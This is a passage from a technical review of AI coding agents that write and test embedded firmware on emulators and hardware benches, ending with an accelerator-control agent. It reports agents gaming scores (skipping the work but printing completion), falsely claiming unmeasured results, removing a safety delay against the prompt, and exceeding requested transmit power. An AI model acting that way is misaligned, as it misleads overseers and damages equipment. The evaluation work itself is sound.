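The agent failed two tasks in all five attempts, and Li and colleagues blame the hardware for both. In one, a 5-volt clock module made the 3.3-volt ESP32-S3 unstable. In the other, the direction that counts as clockwise varies between makes of rotary knob. But Li and colleagues also state that every task had a reference program that worked on its board, which is hard to reconcile with a voltage problem that no firmware can solve. One would also expect a human engineer to notice a voltage mismatch, or to ask which knob the customer had bought, and this agent had no way to ask.

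A more serious problem is that the experts wrote the skills after seeing, for each task, the code that the agent had written without skills, the compiler's errors and what the board did. The agent then retried the same tasks with notes based on its own mistakes. Li and colleagues report no results on tasks that the experts had not seen. Each skill covers a part or a framework rather than a single task, so some of the advice would surely carry over to new tasks with the same parts. It would help least with unfamiliar chips, although those are the ones developers most need advice on.

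The comparison between experts and model is also uneven, because the experts had the failure logs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. The model might have written equally good skills from the same logs. The experiment shows that knowledge grounded in observed failures helps a great deal, but it doesn't show that a person has to supply it.

An agent that can read errors and revise its code should do better than one that gets a single try, so 95% is not an upper limit.

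### What compiling and flashing add

*EmbedAgent* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of compiler messages on EmbedBench, a 2025 test set of 126 cases built from simple parts in a browser-based simulator. The best of ten models, DeepSeek-R1, solved 55.6% of the Arduino cases when given the circuit diagram. The best model at converting working Arduino programs to ESP-IDF succeeded 29.4% of the time.

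Many of the errors were elementary. A push button's contacts bounce as they close, so one press can look like several. A program by Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored the button for 150 milliseconds after each press it counted, but then counted again if the button was still down, so holding it slightly too long would enter two presses.

Xu and colleagues then gave DeepSeek-R1 the compiler's messages for its ESP-IDF programs and let it revise the programs once. The number with syntax errors fell from 43 to 4, but the number that worked rose only from 27 to 35. Most of the repaired programs had other faults that the compiler had not reported.

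The system in *AutoEmbed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests its programs on a real board. It uses GPT-4o by default and runs one loop inside another. The model first writes a program with extra lines that print what the program is doing. The inner loop compiles the program and returns any errors until the program builds. The outer loop flashes it to the board, then calls the model again to compare the printed log with the task and send back corrections. Once the log looks right, the system deletes the extra lines and flashes the program again.

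AutoEmbed completed 86.5% of 355 tasks on four boards, and 80.2% of the hardest group. Yang and colleagues credit the two loops with a 26.2% improvement in the overall completion rate. If that figure is relative, like their reported gains over rival systems, the rate without the loops was about 69%. Extra attempts stopped helping after three rounds of compiling and five of flashing.

Yang and colleagues counted a task as complete when the program's calls to library functions matched a reference, so these figures don't measure whether the hardware behaved correctly. The log is also weak evidence, because the model wrote both the program and the messages it prints. In the paper's own example, an LED should light above 30 °C, and the printed log reveals a fault by showing a reading of 32 °C followed by a message that the LED is off. But the faulty code in the same example would not have produced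 that log. Above 30 °C, it sets the pin to the wrong level and prints that the LED is on. An agent reading that message would have missed the fault, whereas one measuring the pin with an instrument could have caught it.

Deleting the extra lines also changes the program's timing, because printing messages takes time, and a race condition that stayed hidden during the test could then appear. The published procedure does not check the program's behaviour again after this step. Yang and colleagues do acknowledge that the system may not handle concurrent or real-time tasks well, and that intermittent bus errors still need a person.

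Zhao and colleagues ran AutoEmbed with three newer models on their own Arduino tasks and graded the results with hidden hardware tests. It passed 67%, 76% and 82%. A plain coding agent that used the same models and saw only compiler messages passed 81%, 95% and 94%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference partly to AutoEmbed's fixed sequence of steps, which leaves the agent little room to explore library files. Of the programs that AutoEmbed's log check accepted, 24.9% to 37.6% failed the hidden tests, depending on the board. Zhao and colleagues developed a competing system, but the weakness their comparison suggests is visible in AutoEmbed's design.

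### Later models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o are old models as of late 2026. The closest test with newer models is EmbedGym, an emulated environment by Zhao and colleagues, four of whom also worked on IoT-SkillsBench. EmbedGym uses the same three chips and others, but its tasks are different.

| Model and conditions | ESP-IDF on ESP32-S3 | Zephyr on nRF52840 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, single pass, no skills | 62% | 57% |
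| GPT-6.1 Sol, compiler messages only | 91% | 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, full control of emulated inputs | 98% | 95% |

The model accounts for only part of the large jump between the first two rows. GPT-6.1 Sol could also rebuild its code repeatedly, search library files and take up to 100 steps per task. It may also have had an advantage because Zhao and colleagues used it to write the tasks, the reference programs and the hidden tests. A model may find it easier to guess what a vague specification means if it wrote the specification. Models from another company reviewed the tests, and people checked reference programs on real boards, which reduces the concern but does not remove it.

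With every tool available, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 98.2% of the 598 tasks and failed about 11. Some of the passes may also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues ran 30 passing programs from various models on physical boards, and all 30 worked, but with a sample that small the true failure rate could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence). The compass example also shows that a program can appear correct on a board for the wrong reason.

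Missing knowledge explains fewer of the remaining failures. Zhao and colleagues examined 501 failures, across all eight models, in which the agent had full control of the emulated inputs. In 96.8% of them, the agent had tested its program with changing inputs. In 43.1%, the agent overlooked a fault that was visible in the output of its own test. In another 34.9%, it had tried only normal inputs and never the case that failed. In most of the rest, it ran out of steps or budget.

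A skill about pin polarity would not help an agent that overlooks a wrong reading on its own screen. A skill listing unusual inputs to try for each sensor might help with the second group. Neither research team has tested expert skills and live feedback together.

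## Control software with interlocks, tested in simulation

Many of the firmware tasks described so far check whether a board reads a sensor or drives a display correctly. A controller's task is harder because it must keep a machine within safe limits even when a sensor stops reporting. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested seven language models as coding agents on controller software. Each model attempted five tasks under four feedback conditions, three times each, for 420 runs.

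For each task, the agent got a description in ordinary prose and had up to an hour. It could edit only the controller's source code and its own tests. After it submitted the firmware, a hidden evaluation ran in two stages. Unit tests checked the control logic on a PC, and then the firmware had to control a simulated plant while running on an emulated ESP32. Every hidden check corresponded to a requirement in the description.

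| Task | What the controller must do |
|---|---|
| Tank | Start the pump below a level of 30, stop it above 80, keep the last command in between; stop it if data are over a second old |
| Thermal chamber | Keep the temperature near 50 °C with a heater that acts slowly; never exceed 56 °C |
| Pressure vessel | Control a compressor and a vent, using a pressure sensor and a door sensor |
| Mixing tank | Fill and heat together; never heat when the level is below 55 |
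| Filter tank | Filter, let the liquid settle for at least 400 milliseconds, then drain; start again if the liquid turns cloudy |

### The pressure vessel

The pressure vessel is the first of the tasks with explicit interlocks. Its rules are roughly these:

1. While either the pressure or the door reading is missing or too old, keep the compressor off and the vent open.
2. Judge the age of each reading separately. A new pressure reading does not make an old door reading valid.
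3. If the door is open, vent, whatever the pressure.
4. If the door is closed, pressurise below 40 and vent above 60. Between the two, keep the last safe command.
5. Never run the compressor with the vent open.

The controller below is an invented example, not code from the study, but it uses the tank task's one-second age limit. "Vent" stops the compressor and then opens the vent, and "pressurise" closes the vent and then starts the compressor.

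```
when a message arrives:
    last_message = now
    store the pressure or door reading

many times a second:
    if pressure or door is still unknown:   vent
    else if now - last_message > 1000 ms:   vent
    else if door is open:                   vent
    else if pressure < 40:                  pressurise
    else if pressure > 60:                  vent
    else:                                   repeat the last command
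```

This program breaks rule 2. Suppose the door sensor's cable fails while the door is closed, the pressure is 35 and the compressor is running. Pressure messages still arrive ten times a second, and each one resets `last_message`. Five seconds later somebody opens the door. The stored reading is still "closed", so the compressor keeps running. An open vessel cannot build up pressure, so the pressure reading stays below 40 and the program never stops the compressor.

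`last_message` records only that some sensor has reported, but the program acts as if both have. The Therac-25's editing fault involved a similar mistake with its cursor variable. The fix is to store a separate arrival time for each sensor and check both.

Rule 5 is also easy to break. The firmware sends its commands as lines of text, one for each actuator, so changing from venting to pressurising takes two commands. If it starts the compressor before it closes the vent, both are on for a moment. A test that checks only the final state would miss this overlap.

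### How an agent's own tests can pass

An agent that wrote the faulty controller might test it like this:

| Test | Correct response | Faulty controller |
|---|---|---|
| Door closed, pressure 35 | Compressor on | Correct |
| Door closed, pressure 65 | Vent open | Correct |
| Pressure rises from 35 to 50 | Compressor stays on | Correct |
| Door opens at pressure 35 | Vent open | Correct |
| All messages stop | Vent open | Correct |
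| Only the door messages stop | Vent open | Compressor stays on |

The first five tests cover every branch of the program, and all pass. The agent wrote the fault because it treated a silent sensor as one event rather than two, and it would probably leave out the last test for the same reason. García-Carrasco and colleagues call such passing results "false greens". Their pump controller could produce another if it failed to keep the last command while the level was between low and high.

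Research on ordinary software suggests that an agent's tests tend to repeat the mistakes in its code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty Python programs that five language models had written, then had models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code exposed about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written without it. Both figures are low partly because the researchers kept faults that were hard to find. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

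Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, studied agents that had understood the specification and written correct programs. The researchers planted 46 faults in three small services and checked which tests caught them. Tests from a second agent that started afresh from the specification caught more faults than the original agent's tests, although they occasionally expected the wrong result. Using another company's model for the second agent did not improve detection further. An agent that had never seen the faulty vessel controller would have at least a fair chance of turning rule 2 into a test for each sensor.

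Writing more tests does not seem to be enough. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, told agents to write more or fewer new test files while trying to repair 500 faults in Python projects. The number of repaired faults changed by at most 13 for any of the four models compared, and no change was statistically significant. The test files also printed values more often than they checked them. A printed value cannot fail a test, so the agent has to notice if it is wrong. Agents working on emulated boards often overlooked wrong readings in their own output.

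### Results when the agent judged its own work

In the main condition, the agent could build, test and run its firmware as often as it liked, then submit once, and it got no feedback from the hidden evaluation. The other three conditions were a single submission without the testing tools, repeated submissions with only "pass" or "fail" as feedback, and repeated submissions with details of the failed checks. Each cell below gives the number of passes out of 15 runs.

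| Model | One attempt, no testing tools | Own tests only (main condition) | Told pass or fail | Told which checks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All (of 105) | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

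In the main condition, gpt-5.4 passed the pressure vessel task all three times, and qwen3.5-27B passed it twice. Three other Qwen models (35B-A3B, 9B and 4B) usually failed at the unit tests, and qwen3.5-2B usually submitted nothing. The filter tank was the hardest task, and only gpt-5.4 solved it, in two of three runs. In the third run, its firmware passed the unit tests but failed with the simulated plant. On the mixing tank task, gpt-5.4-mini's firmware failed in the same way every time. A team that tested the logic only on a PC would have accepted this firmware.

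The strongest model also tested least. It ran its own tests an average of 2.6 times per run, while qwen3.5-9B averaged 38.5 and passed only two runs. A model that starts with worse code has more to repair, so this doesn't mean that testing does harm. But a long record of passing self-tests is poor evidence that the firmware works.

The Qwen models could probably have done better. García-Carrasco and colleagues ran them in compressed form on one consumer graphics card, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They chose this set-up to compare model sizes fairly, and engineers can learn little from it about the best results these models can achieve.

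### How much 14 passes out of 15 can show

The 14 passes of gpt-5.4 are 93% of its runs, but its true pass rate, meaning the share it would pass if the experiment went on indefinitely, could be quite different. García-Carrasco and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval from 70.2% to 98.8%. They use the Wilson method, which keeps every true rate *p* that lies close enough to the observed rate *p̂*:

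|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p̂* = 14/15 and *n* = 15, the two ends of the interval are the values of *p* that make the sides equal.

A direct calculation shows why the range is so wide. An agent with a true pass rate of 80% would get 14 or 15 passes with probability

15 × 0.8¹⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.17

An agent with a true success rate of 80% would do at least this well in about one of every six experiments. At a true rate of 70%, the chance falls to about 3.5%. An agent with a true rate of 99% would still have about a 14% chance of failing at least one of 15 runs.

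The usual textbook formula puts the observed rate *p̂* under the square root instead of *p*. For 14 out of 15, it gives a range from 81% to an impossible 106%. For 15 out of 15, it gives 100% with no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson range starts at about 80%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that such formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem, fail for small samples, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results.

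Even the Wilson interval is too optimistic as a guide to new controllers. It treats the 15 runs as independent, but they were three attempts at each of five tasks, and failures tend to cluster by task. The model gpt-5.4 solved four of the five tasks on every attempt, and the same formula applied to tasks instead of runs gives a range from 38% to 96%. The five tasks were also not a random sample of control problems.

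The differences between models are uncertain for the same reason. The one-run gap between qwen3.5-27B and gpt-5.4-mini is too small to show which is better. If gpt-5.4 and qwen3.5-27B were equally good, a gap at least as large as 14 against 9 out of 15 would arise by chance about 8% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Fifteen runs are also far too few to show that a failure rate is low enough for a machine that can kill a patient.

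### What more feedback changed

Access to the testing tools raised the total only from 37 passes to 39. Zhao and colleagues found a clearer benefit, of 4.9 to 14.7 percentage points per model. The two results may be compatible, because García-Carrasco and colleagues calculated that 15 runs per condition can reliably detect only differences of about 44 points or more. Their agents also had to write their own tests and programs to exercise the firmware, while Zhao and colleagues supplied simple commands for setting a sensor or pressing a button.

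Feedback from the hidden evaluation helped more. The total rose to 48 when the feedback showed only whether the agent had passed, and to 56 when it also listed the failed checks. Some of this gain came from extra attempts, because agents in both conditions could resubmit until the hour ran out. The rise from 48 to 56 therefore better reflects the value of the details. Both GPT models passed one fewer run with the details, so the whole rise came from the Qwen models. qwen3.5-9B went from three passes to seven, which suggests that it could fix faults it could not find by itself.

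The one-submission limit in the main condition is not entirely clear. In the paper's results, qwen3.5-4B averaged 12.7 hidden evaluations per run in that condition, which is hard to reconcile with the limit. The agents did not see the outcomes, so any extra evaluations probably helped them little, but the discrepancy makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Detailed feedback also weakens the hidden tests as evidence. An agent that keeps revising until a fixed set of checks passes may satisfy the checks without satisfying the rules they are meant to test. García-Carrasco and colleagues had no second set of unseen tests to measure how often this happened. Sion and April propose a compromise in which a separate verifier gives the developer an input that makes the program fail and names the requirement it breaks, without revealing the test. For the vessel, the verifier would report that the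 compressor kept running after the door messages stopped. The agent could then fix the fault, and the remaining tests would still be independent of the agent.

### What the emulator leaves out

The simulated plants always obey commands and respond identically to identical inputs. This makes the experiment repeatable but removes many of the faults that interlocks exist to handle. On a real vessel, a relay with welded contacts could keep the compressor running after the firmware tried to switch it off. A vessel with a dangerous compressor should therefore also have a door switch that cuts the compressor's power without relying on the software, which is the lesson of the Therac-20's independent circuits.

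Sensor faults are also simpler in the simulation. A failed sensor either stops sending messages or sends a line of text that reports a fault. A real analogue pressure sensor with a broken wire may instead read zero. Zero looks like a valid low pressure, so a controller that followed all five rules would start the compressor. Real readings also contain noise, which the simulated ones lack.

The emulator gives only limited evidence about timing. García-Carrasco and colleagues list sensor jitter (irregular timing), communication delays, start-up behaviour and watchdog behaviour among the effects that only real hardware can fully reveal. A watchdog is a timer that restarts a chip when its program hangs. If this happens on the vessel, the firmware loses its stored readings, and the compressor may keep running until the restarted program takes control. The five tasks do not test recovery from a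 restart. Agents that work with real boards and instruments have to deal with all of these effects.

Zhao and colleagues tested two models newer than gpt-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, on other tasks. Either might well pass all 15 runs in the main condition, but its true failure rate on these five tasks could still be as high as about 20%.

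## Agents that flash, measure and debug real hardware

On a physical bench, a coding agent can flash its firmware onto a real board and measure what the board does. These tests include the noise, delays and start-up behaviour that emulators tend to leave out. *LoopHIL*, by a team at the National University of Singapore, tested six language models on such a bench by having them build radio links.

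Radio links are hard to test because checking one device alone can't show that the link works. The devices must have compatible settings for frequency, power, timing and packet format. The harder tasks also use a backscatter tag, a small device with no transmitter of its own, which sends data by switching its antenna to change how it reflects another transmitter's signal. If the tag's timer is off by half a percent, the firmware still compiles and runs without an error, but the receiver rejects its packets.

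### The LoopHIL experiment

| Task | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Carrier | Transmit a steady signal at 868 MHz with a power of 1 milliwatt |
| Simple link | Send packets by turning a signal on and off, and decode 100 of them |
| Backscatter | Program the tag to send packets in the same way, and decode 100 of them |
| Commercial receiver | Program the tag to send packets by switching between two tones; an off-the-shelf receiver must accept 500 |

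Each model tried each task twice. In the baseline run, it worked in its vendor's ordinary coding agent, with the bench attached. In the other run, it could reach the bench only through the LoopHIL harness. The harness limited what the radios could transmit and supplied tested tools for each device, instruments that reported features such as frequency instead of raw samples, and skills. The skills drew on general radio experience, whereas those in Li and colleagues' experiment came from experts who had seen the agent fail at the same tasks.

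The harness also ran its own checks in a fixed order, stopped at the first failure and reported which device was probably at fault. For example, it checked the carrier before the tag, because an error in the carrier would make the tag's signal look wrong too. The agent had to write a specification before these checks began, which the harness locked so that the agent could not make its own test easier.

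The baseline agents had the same hardware and could use it, so the results measure the value of the harness rather than the value of access to hardware. The paper's abstract, however, describes the experiment as a comparison of agents with and without hardware in the loop.

### Results by model

| Models | Completed in the baseline | Completed with the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra) | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
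| Mid-tier (Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Small (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna) | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| All | 13 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

The frontier models had little room to improve and gained only one completion, by GPT-6 Astra on the commercial receiver task. The mid-tier models gained the most. The small models received the same diagnoses as the others but often repeated the failure that the harness had just reported.

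Four of the six extra completions came from the commercial receiver task, where the total rose from one of six to five. There, the baseline agents had to configure the receiver from scratch, while the harness had tools that did much of this work. One well-made tool may explain most of the gain. The researchers tested the harness as a whole, so their results cannot show how much the instruments, skills and checks each contributed.

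Each combination of model, task and condition also had only one run. If an agent would complete a task half the time under either condition, a single pair of runs would show a gain from the harness a quarter of the time. The overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single pair. In six pairs only one of the two runs succeeded, and it was always the one with the harness. If the harness made no difference, the chance of all six pairs agreeing in either direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The pairs share models and tasks, so they are not fully independent, and the evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests.

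GPT-5.6 Luna's results show that a single run is weak evidence of what a model can do. With the harness, it completed the commercial receiver task, which only one model had managed in the baseline, but failed to transmit a plain carrier.

### Unsupported claims

At the end of each run, the agent left a file of results, such as the number of packets received and the error rate. To verify these numbers, an independent check decoded the agent's radio recording with its own decoders and confirmed that the recording came from the radio. On the commercial receiver task, it also compared the agent's log with what the receiver had printed. If the reported numbers met the task's thresholds but failed this check, the run counted as an unsupported claim.

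The two small models made all the unsupported claims, seven in the baseline and four with the harness. Some agents wrote the expected answer into their programs. Others reported a value that no measurement could produce, or generated the "measurement" in software.

The small models failed seven of their eight baseline runs and claimed success in all seven. Anyone relying on the agents' reports would have credited the small models with eight successes out of eight, the frontier models with seven, and all the models together with 20 of 24, when the actual total was 13. Small models are also tempting because a baseline run with one cost about $0.06, compared with $0.98 for a frontier model.

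The frontier and mid-tier models failed four baseline runs in total and made no unsupported claims in any of them. This is encouraging, but four failures is a very small sample. A model that falsely claimed success in half of its failures would have about a 6% chance of making no false claims in four failures.

The harness was supposed to let an agent report success only after all checks had passed. Four unsupported claims got through anyway, and the paper does not explain how. For a safety-critical device, the final test should probably run on equipment that the agent cannot write to, with results sent straight to a person or a separate program.

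### Power limits and a second goal

The carrier task specified a power of 1 milliwatt. Baseline agents transmitted at up to about 19 decibels above that, or nearly 80 milliwatts. Four of the six baseline runs still counted as complete, so the pass criteria apparently did not cover power.

With the harness, every run transmitted the requested power because code checked each command before it reached the radio. Giving the agent the same instruction in a prompt had not been enough. However, the harness calculates some quantities, including the tag's emissions, from values that the agent's firmware declares. Firmware that declared one frequency and used another might pass the harness's checks, and only a measurement would reveal the difference. A limit built into the hardware would not depend on the declared values.

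The researchers then repeated the commercial receiver task with an energy meter and asked the agents to reduce the tag's power consumption once the link worked. Completions fell from five of six to one with the harness, and rose from one to two in the baseline. The extra work used part of the same time limit, and each change to save power could shift the tag's timing. The commercial receiver tolerates much less timing error than the harness's checks do, so a change could pass those checks and still stop the receiver from decoding anything. This happened in one run after the agent changed how the tag sent its data, and the agent undid the change.

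In six of these 12 runs, the agents measured the tag's power, and in five of those six they reduced it by 19% to 96%. The largest savings came from letting the processor sleep. But in three runs the agents reported power figures they had never measured, and in another they reported a saving although consumption had risen. The paper does not identify which models made these reports, so the stronger models could be among them.

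Adding an instrument does not always help. When the researchers attached a logic analyser, which records when a pin switches on and off, to the tag in the backscatter task, completions rose from four to five with the harness and fell from three to two in the baseline. Either change could be chance. The difference in use was clearer. Every agent with the harness used the analyser, but only two baseline agents captured anything with it. One baseline agent saw that the tag's processor was not running and blamed the wiring.

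### Embedded Arena and its scores

*Embedded Arena* (Zhang, Le Metzger and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as agents on tasks with no single right answer. An agent had to fit a neural network into a microcontroller's small memory, reduce the electricity a board used, or keep a chip cool. After each attempt, a harness compiled the program, ran it on a real board and returned a score. Each model had up to ten attempts per run.

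Zhang and colleagues varied how much information the agents received. Some agents received only a pass-or-fail result and the score. Others also had datasheets and other documents, and a third group had the documents and full feedback, including the board's printed output and its use of memory or current. The table gives the average share of attempts that produced working firmware within the task's limits.

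| Task | Score only | With documents | With full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect objects on a MAX78000 chip | 0% | 3.3% | 27.5% |
| Transcribe speech on an STM32N6 chip | 16.7% | 19.2% | 36.7% |
| Keep peak current at or below 32 milliamps | 15.9% | 38.3% | 46.7% |
| Reduce energy per detection | 25.0% | 38.3% | 68.3% |
| Keep a chip at or below 37 °C in a room at 25 °C | 13.3% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
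| Keep a chip at or below 51 °C on a warm surface | 10.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract claims that frontier models "fail entirely" without hardware feedback. This is true of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the object detection task, but GPT-5.4 succeeded at that task in 40% of its attempts when given documents and a high reasoning setting, and models often succeeded at the other tasks. Even the agents with the least information received a result from the real board, so the experiment compares a little hardware feedback with a lot.

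Full feedback gave the best average on every task, but some models did worse with it. On the peak current task, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 90% with documents alone to 70% with full feedback, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 70% to 30%. Each figure seems to come from a single run of ten attempts. Since an agent builds each attempt on earlier ones, ten attempts are much weaker evidence than ten separate runs.

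In the best results, GPT-5.4 lowered the temperature of a chip running a small language model from 55 °C to 32.4 °C, and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced an object detector that scored 18.0% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 14.2% for a human expert's version.

A high success rate did not always mean lower energy use. The original firmware used 243 millijoules per detection. With full feedback, GPT-5.4 reduced this to 142. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced working firmware in 80% of its attempts, but its best version used slightly more energy than the original. Gemini 3 Flash's best version used 611 millijoules.

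Agents also raised their scores by switching off the camera, giving the neural network dummy images or printing the completion message without doing the work. A second language model examined the firmware's behaviour and rejected these attempts. Zhang and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

The original MAX78000 firmware had a safeguard: it waited two seconds after start-up before entering deep sleep, because without this delay the chip can lock its debugging connection. The prompt told agents not to remove the delay, but some removed it to save power, and the board locked until a person reset it. Judged by the score alone, the delay wasted energy. A safety check on a medical machine can look similarly wasteful because it changes nothing in almost every session.

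### Faults found on two engineers' benches

*Giving Claude Code a Logic Analyser* (Molloy, 2026) describes a much smaller set-up. Derek Molloy, a professor at Dublin City University, connected a coding agent to a development board and an inexpensive measuring instrument. In one evening, the measurements showed that the agent's changes had not had the intended effect in two builds. They also revealed a 10-microsecond delay in the response to a button, which he says nobody would find by reading the source code.

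Another fault was a voltage reading that had clipped, or stopped at the limit of what the instrument could register, but still looked realistic. The Therac-25's saturated ion chambers misled its operators in much the same way. An agent that relies on an instrument needs a way to tell when a reading is out of range.

Molloy's harness checks that the board is running the latest build, because an agent can otherwise test an old version and report that the new one works. It also compares measurements with expected values recorded in advance and stops the agent from finishing while a build remains unmeasured. Molloy chose a board that the agent could flash without help, whereas a cheaper one needed someone to press its reset button twice each time.

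*Using Codex with Hardware In The Loop for Microcontrollers* (tsp, 2026) describes how an engineer had an agent write firmware for a device on a Modbus network, an industrial system in which each device has an address. The agent could compile and flash the firmware and exchange messages with the device. A person then noticed that a new address took effect as soon as it was written, instead of after a restart. Once told of the fault, the agent reproduced it, loaded diagnostic versions that printed the old and new addresses, corrected the code and confirmed the repair on the board.

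The engineer describes the project as small and very easy. The agent debugged a known fault well, but it had already written and tested the firmware without finding that fault. Neither account gives the number of faults the bench missed, and both come from people describing systems they built.

### What a bench cannot establish by itself

A HIL test can show that firmware behaved correctly on particular hardware under the conditions chosen for the test. A long list of passed tests may therefore miss several kinds of failure.

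A short hardware test can easily miss rare timing faults. Swami (2026), in *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough*, ran the same image classifier in two ways on a small computer under heavy load. Both versions passed the accuracy tests. In one, 99% of runs finished within 10.9 milliseconds. In the other, the slowest 1% took at least 165 milliseconds, missing the 100-millisecond deadline. If exactly one run in a hundred is late, a test of 20 runs has an 82% chance of including no late ones.

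A rare fault that occurs on average once in N independent tries takes about 3N tries to detect with 95% confidence. The Therac-25's rollover, at one chance in 256, needed 766. To show with the same confidence that a fault occurs less than once in a million sessions, a bench would need to run about three million sessions without a failure. At 12 seconds each, the beam time of a common linac session, this would take about 417 days. Thirty benches could do it in two weeks, but only if the test sessions resembled real ones, including the unusual corrections that beginners made on the Therac-20.

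When engineers suspect a particular fault, varying the timing in small steps is much quicker, as it would have been for the rollover. An agent can run such a test all night. The emulator built by Zhao and colleagues suits this kind of test because it controls time in steps of less than 0.1 milliseconds and repeats a test exactly. Engineers still need the real board to check whether the emulator's timing is right.

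Bench tests can also miss worn and failed parts, because a bench usually contains one working example of each part, wired correctly. Engineers can add a loose connection or a stuck relay on purpose, so hans (2026), in *Using Claude Code for embedded work*, a discussion on an electronics forum, overstates the problem by saying that an automated test rig cannot check for intermittent connections or wrongly mounted parts. But engineers have to think of the failure first, and some failures take months to develop. Zhang and colleagues used their system to build a camera for detecting elk on farmland. The farmer's earlier, commercial cameras had failed after a few months because moisture got in. The researchers suggest adding component ageing to future tests, but their present scores do not include it.

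Combinations of faults quickly become too numerous to test. If a machine has 20 possible single faults, testing each one alone takes 20 tests. For two faults, the order and the delay between them may matter, and with 80 possible delays there are 20 × 19 × 80 = 30,400 tests. At one a minute, they would take three weeks. Testing three faults the same way would take about 83 years. Engineers therefore have to choose the combinations that could cause harm, which requires a hazard analysis as well as a test bench.

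Missing requirements are harder still, because a test needs a rule to check the result against. The person who noticed the Modbus fault knew how such a device should behave. The 19-decibel excess in *LoopHIL* is a related problem, because the request was in the prompt but apparently not in the pass criteria. Likewise, a test on a linac bench would flag a strong beam current with a low dose reading only if someone had specified that this combination is suspect.

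### Wear and damage to the bench

An agent can flash a board hundreds of times in a day, far more often than most people would. Manufacturers commonly rate a microcontroller's flash memory for about 10,000 rewrites. An agent that flashed a board every two minutes without stopping would reach that number in two weeks. Relays and connectors wear out too. A worn board may fail tests that the firmware should pass, and the agent may start trying to fix code that is already correct.

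Agents can also destroy a board with one command or one piece of bad advice. *BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) tested whether language models could judge if a proposed operation was safe for a particular development board, using 298 cases drawn from manufacturers' documents. In one case, the user connects a 9-volt supply to a pin that accepts 6 to 16 volts on an Arduino Due but no more than 5.5 volts on an Arduino MKR WiFi 1010. Gemma-3-12B classified the connection as safe for both boards, even though its prompt contained the limits.

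The best result was 69% correct, compared with 48% for answering "unsafe" every time. The six models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, so the frontier models that did well in LoopHIL might score much higher. The cases covered only single operations. The researchers left out 17 rules about cumulative effects because their method could not represent how long a stress lasted. A good score would therefore not show that an agent can avoid gradually wearing out a bench.

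The safest approach is to make damage impossible where that is affordable, for example by using a power supply that cannot exceed the board's limit. Elsewhere, the harness can block dangerous commands, and a person can control the few operations that cannot be undone. Molloy's settings do this by sorting commands into those the agent may run freely, those it must ask about and those it must never run.

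Damage that leaves a board running is harder to notice. If a sensor starts reading 5% low, an agent may add a correction that makes every test pass, and the firmware will then be wrong on every undamaged board. Resetting the bench before each run, as in LoopHIL, clears old software settings but does not repair hardware. Engineers can catch some of this damage by regularly flashing a program that is known to work and comparing its readings with earlier ones. Testing the finished firmware on a board the agent has never used would catch more.

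## Agents that operate particle accelerators and laboratory apparatus

The coding agents described so far acted as developers, but an agent that ran a linac would be an operator. The most similar agents that have been tested run research accelerators and laboratory apparatus.

### The Accelerator Assistant

The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, is a synchrotron, where electrons circling in a ring give off X-rays for experiments at more than 40 stations called beamlines. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes the Accelerator Assistant, a language-model agent that staff can use from every workstation in the control room.

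The ring's control system has more than 230,000 variables, including settings and sensor readings. The agent finds the ones it needs with a lookup tool that covers about 10,000 of the most important. It can read current and archived values and change settings by writing a Python script, which the harness runs in an isolated container. Scripts are read-only by default, and an operator must approve any script that writes to the machine.

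Hellert and colleagues say only that the agent worked under the same safety constraints as a human operator. They do not say how many variables it may change. Osprey, the software framework under the Accelerator Assistant, can restrict an agent to a list of variables and a range for each, but Hellert and colleagues present these restrictions as options for other facilities and do not report any that the Berkeley ring used.

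The main demonstration concerned insertion devices, which are rows of magnets that make the electrons wiggle and give off X-rays. Operators tune a device by changing the gap between its rows. A user asked the agent, in a few sentences, to check whether the height of the electron beam depended on the direction in which a gap was changing. The agent drew up a complete plan, which people could inspect, and then worked through it:

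1. A small language model converted "the last three days" into exact dates.
2. The lookup tool matched phrases such as "ID gap" and "beam size" to the names of variables.
3. The agent retrieved three days of gap records, and its first script found the largest and smallest gap of each device.
4. A second script moved each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back, in 30 steps each way. After each step it waited five seconds and measured the beam height five times.
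5. A third script plotted the results, which showed no significant difference between the two directions, as physicists would expect.

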